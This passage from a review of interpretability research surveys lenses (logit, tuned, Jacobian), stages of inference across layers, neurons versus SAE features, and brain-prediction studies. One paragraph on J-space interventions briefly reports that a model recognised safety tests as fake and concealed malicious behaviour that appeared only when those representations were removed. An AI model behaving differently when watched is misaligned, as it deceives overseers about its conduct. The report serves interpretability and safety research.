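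Lenses turn a layer's vector into token scores without labelled examples. The logit lens, which *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) credits to the blogger nostalgebraist, assumes that a direction means the same thing at layer 5 as at the output. The tuned lens relaxes this assumption, but it mostly shows how far the model's prediction has progressed. Many other variants exist, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) explains a family of them.

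### Stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in eight models. Deleting a layer removes its output from the residual stream's running sum. Swapping two layers keeps both outputs but reverses the order in which the layers run. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. The main exception was deleting the first layer, which ruined the predictions.

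From these and other tests, they proposed that language models work in four stages. SAE studies have found something similar at each one:

| Stage | Where | Proposed work | Related SAE finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combines each token with its neighbours, for example to join the pieces of a word | Many features respond to a single token |
| Feature engineering | Rest of the first half | Builds features for entities and the task | Few features are tied to particular tokens |
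| Prediction ensembling | Second half | Many components push towards possible next tokens | In Llama, a growing share of features promote particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | End of the model | Removes features that the prediction no longer needs | In small BERT models, fewer features are active |

Later work supports the order of the stages better than their boundaries. In Liu and Deng's survey of Llama, features that promote tokens overtook those that recognise them about a third of the way through the model. Qian and Scherrer found that Gemma 3 4B settled on a particular non-English language only about 70% of the way through. The stages probably overlap, and where each one starts seems to depend on the task.

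The swapping result also bears on how much changes at each layer. If layer 6 needed features that only layer 5 creates, it would lack them if it ran first. Yet Balcells and colleagues counted more than half of the features in GPT-2 small as appearing or disappearing at each layer. Both results can be true if most of the new features have little effect, or if much of the turnover is an artifact of the SAEs. However, accuracy is a coarse measure, because a model can often predict the next token from nearby words even if it has lost more complex information.

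### A workspace in the middle layers

The logit lens often gives meaningless results in early and middle layers, so researchers could mistake a limit of the lens for a lack of content. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. For each layer L, the Anthropic team calculated a matrix

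J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream after layer L at position t)

over 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions where t′ is at or after t. The derivative shows how a small change in the stream at layer L changes the stream at the end of the model. The token scores are then

softmax(W · norm(Jx))

where W is the output matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The J-lens therefore covers what the model might say later as well as its next token. Averaging over many contexts separates a general tendency to mention a concept from its use in one particular prompt.

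The earlier crosscoder example shows how the two lenses differ. The direction for French was (0.6, 0.8) after layer 6 and (0.8, −0.6) after layer 7. Suppose it then stays the same until the output, where the row of W for a French word is also (0.8, −0.6). Without the rescaling, the logit lens gives the layer 6 direction a score of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If J turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0.8, −0.6), the J-lens gives the same direction a score of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

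In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens results were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. In the middle layers, they often showed concepts that were neither in the input nor about to appear in the output. Asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply counted, while the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". In the last few layers, the top words switched to the predicted next token.

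Gurnee and colleagues call the sparse combinations of J-lens directions the J-space and compare it to the global workspace, which, in one theory, the brain uses to broadcast a small amount of information to many specialised processes. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, find several close similarities between the two. The findings about layers don't depend on that comparison.

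Interventions show that the model uses these directions. When the team suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and parse its input but did poorly at more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model recognised the test. Removing those representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the model otherwise concealed. The team could also swap two concepts. If a vector had a strength of 4 for "Spain" and 1 for "Italy", the swap would make these 1 and 4 and leave everything perpendicular to the two directions unchanged.

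The J-lens is also a kind of dictionary, with one direction for each token in the vocabulary. But its directions come from their effects on the output, so they don't depend on a random seed or a choice of width. This makes the J-lens independent evidence that the middle layers hold abstract content. Arad and colleagues found that features at middle depths scored low for both input and output. This may be because their scores used the logit lens, which could have missed meanings that the J-lens would show.

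The evidence covers only part of what the middle layers do. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, and the basic lens finds only concepts that fit in one token. The boundary a third of the way through the layers may also come partly from the lens, because a linear approximation that starts earlier has to cover more layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in the October edition of *Circuits Updates* that some token positions add very noisy gradients to the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, so better lenses may find readable content in earlier layers.

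### Neurons that keep their meaning

The J-lens corrects for representations that change between layers, but the outputs of individual neurons seem to change little. A neuron here is a hidden unit in a layer's MLP. It adds aw to the residual stream, where the activation a varies from token to token and the output vector w is fixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the stream.

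One neuron at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel, though these inputs look unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

To find out whether an output means the same thing at different depths, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers. The J-lens formula helps to explain the logic of this test. Adding a vector w at layer L changes the token scores by approximately

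W J w

where J is the matrix for that layer. If the vector from the "John" neuron still promotes "John" when researchers add it at layer 20, then the later layers treat it in much the same way at both depths. If each layer used its own coordinates, the moved vector would promote something else or have no clear effect. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

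The transformer's design probably explains some of this stability in meaning across layers, because a vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Even when a vector keeps its meaning, the layers in between may not use it, and they may not compute similar things.

The result can still fit with SAE studies that find changing features, because an SAE may store a combination of outputs as one feature. Suppose p, q, r, s and t are perpendicular directions of length 1 that keep their meanings throughout the model. In texts about weddings, neurons have added p and q by layer 10, and others have added r, s and t by layer 14. The two SAEs might then learn these decoder directions:

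layer 10: (p + q) / √2

layer 14: (p + q + r + s + t) / √5

The layer 10 and layer 14 features have a cosine similarity of 2/√10, or about 0.63. With a cutoff of 0.7, the layer 10 feature would count as vanished and the layer 14 feature as new, although every original direction is still there with the same meaning. This could also help explain why directions drifted in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder. Separate random seeds can't be the cause there, because all the layers shared one dictionary.

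For separately trained SAEs, the random seed may matter much more. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares two SAEs trained on the MLP output at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Each had 262,144 features, of which 64 could be active at once. Only 4.8% of the features in one SAE matched a feature in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder.

Most of the features that recurred were close to single neurons. The study counted a feature as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.5 with the same neuron's output vector. Neuron features made up 4.4% of the dictionary but 19% of the activations. Of the neuron features, 83% recurred in the other SAE, compared with 1.2% of the remaining features.

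The overlap is far below the 30–42% that Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps because these dictionaries are wider. Since two SAEs on the same layer share so few features, we could infer almost nothing about the model from a low match rate between neighbouring layers. The features most likely to recur would also be tied to one layer's neurons, so a neighbouring layer would match them only if its neurons had similar output vectors. These figures apply to MLP outputs, and SAEs on the residual stream may behave differently.

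### Neurons compared with SAE features

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) go further in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* and argue for studying neurons instead of learned features. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP units for each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons had one main role in the model's computations.

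The team also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The model also used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was removed, this simulation repaired 73% of the damage that it could have repaired. The first test is fairly easy, since a vague description can be enough. The simulation is stronger evidence, though it covers only strong activations.

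Cammarata's companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, the main reason for using SAEs. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on depth and on what counts as one job.

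Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two directly with SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. They tested every layer of five models. The following results are for the middle layers of two of them, with SAEs trained on MLP outputs:

| What the test used | Explained variance, Gemma 2 2B | Explained variance, Llama-3.1-8B | Probing accuracy, Gemma 2 2B | Probing accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama-3.1-8B |
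|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 70% | 59% | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
| All neurons | 100% | 100% | 0.827 | 0.876 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 16% | 24% | 0.768 | 0.832 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Neurons of a model with random weights | 100% | 100% | 0.798 | 0.837 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

SAE features did slightly better than neurons on probing but had more absorption. The small probing gap is weak evidence for either side because scores varied widely between tasks and even the random network did fairly well.

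The SAEs' clearest advantage is that they describe a vector with few active features. The neurons reproduce the MLP output exactly only when all of them are kept, and the ten strongest capture less than a quarter of its variance. This is consistent with Goodfire's result, because removing the weakest 92.2% of neurons in a layer of 10,000 would still leave 780 active, many more than the usual number of active SAE features. Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the neurons. They suspect that some of these features are artifacts of the transcoder, but others could represent combinations of neurons that are important in the model.

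Other evidence also favours learned directions over neurons for some purposes. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an early image model, gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, though it didn't test SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

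Each neuron belongs to one layer by design, so neuron outputs show what each layer's MLP adds without the need to match SAE dictionaries across layers. But they don't show what attention adds and, unlike a residual-stream SAE, they don't give a short description of everything in the residual stream at a given depth.

### Brain recordings

In many studies, the middle layers of language models are also the best at predicting human brain activity. Researchers record people's brain activity while they listen to stories, give the same stories to a model, and train a regression to predict the recordings from the activations at one layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* used SAEs to investigate why the middle layers predict best.

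The recordings came from functional MRI scans of eight people who each heard about six hours of stories. The researchers trained SAEs on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. They tested each regression on stories not used to fit it. Predictions were best at layers 20 to 24 of GPT-2 XL and layers 12 to 16 of Llama, roughly 40–50% of the way through each model. The original activations gave almost the same curve as the SAE reconstructions, so the peak in the middle doesn't come from the SAEs.

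The team then repeated the predictions for GPT-2 XL with one type of feature at a time. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual responses. The last column is the semantic result divided by the result for all features:

| Layer | All features | Semantic | Syntactic | Prediction | Lexical | Random set of the same size as the semantic one | Semantic as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
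| 4 | 0.195 | 0.098 | 0.105 | 0.043 | 0.112 | 0.091 | 50% |
| 12 | 0.258 | 0.189 | 0.121 | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.297 | 0.271 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.031 | 0.187 | 91% |
| 24 | 0.304 | 0.285 | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.019 | 0.198 | 94% |
| 36 | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.109 | 0.114 | 0.011 | 0.154 | 76% |
| 44 | 0.198 | 0.132 | 0.078 | 0.098 | 0.008 | 0.107 | 67% |

Semantic features alone reached 94% of the peak correlation, or 88% by explained variance. But the random set reached 65%, and random features with the same total variance as the semantic ones reached 70%. All the other feature types together reached 62%. The different types therefore carry much of the same information, and only 52% of the explained variance was unique to semantic features.

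The random set also did best at layer 24. That may be because its size varied with the number of semantic features, which peaked there at 41% of the dictionary. Lexical features were most common at layer 0 (55%) and prediction features at layer 44 (37%). These counts support the usual order from words to meaning to prediction, but they depend on GPT-4's labels. When the researchers reclassified the 11% of semantic features that human annotators had rejected, the correlation fell from 0.285 to 0.274, so labelling errors of that size don't change the main result.

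An ablation test is harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced the semantic features with their average values, explained variance reportedly fell by 0.14. But the full regression had explained only 0.092 of the variance, so a fall that large would require predictions worse than guessing the average response. The test also changed only the regression's input, so it can't show that the language model or the brain uses these features.

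The scans may favour semantic features too. Each image covers about two seconds, during which a person hears several words. A feature for a topic can stay active that long, whereas a feature for one word is averaged with the features for nearby words. The explained variance of 0.092 is small in absolute terms, although some of the variance in the recordings is noise that no model could predict.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) reports a less uniform result for Gemma 2 2B. The study used existing brain scans of eight people listening to 200 sentences. In brain areas that respond to hard-to-process sentences, surprisal (how improbable the words are under the model) predicted the responses as well as SAE features did. In areas that respond to abstract or concrete content, SAE features improved the predictions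 considerably.

Two of the features that often predicted brain responses fired on the first token of any text. Because Lepori and colleagues averaged each feature over the sentence, these two tracked sentence length. A feature can therefore predict brain activity without representing meaning. The study supports using SAE features to interpret brain recordings, but it can't test whether the middle layers are best because it mainly used layer 12 of the model's 26, with some checks at layer 14.
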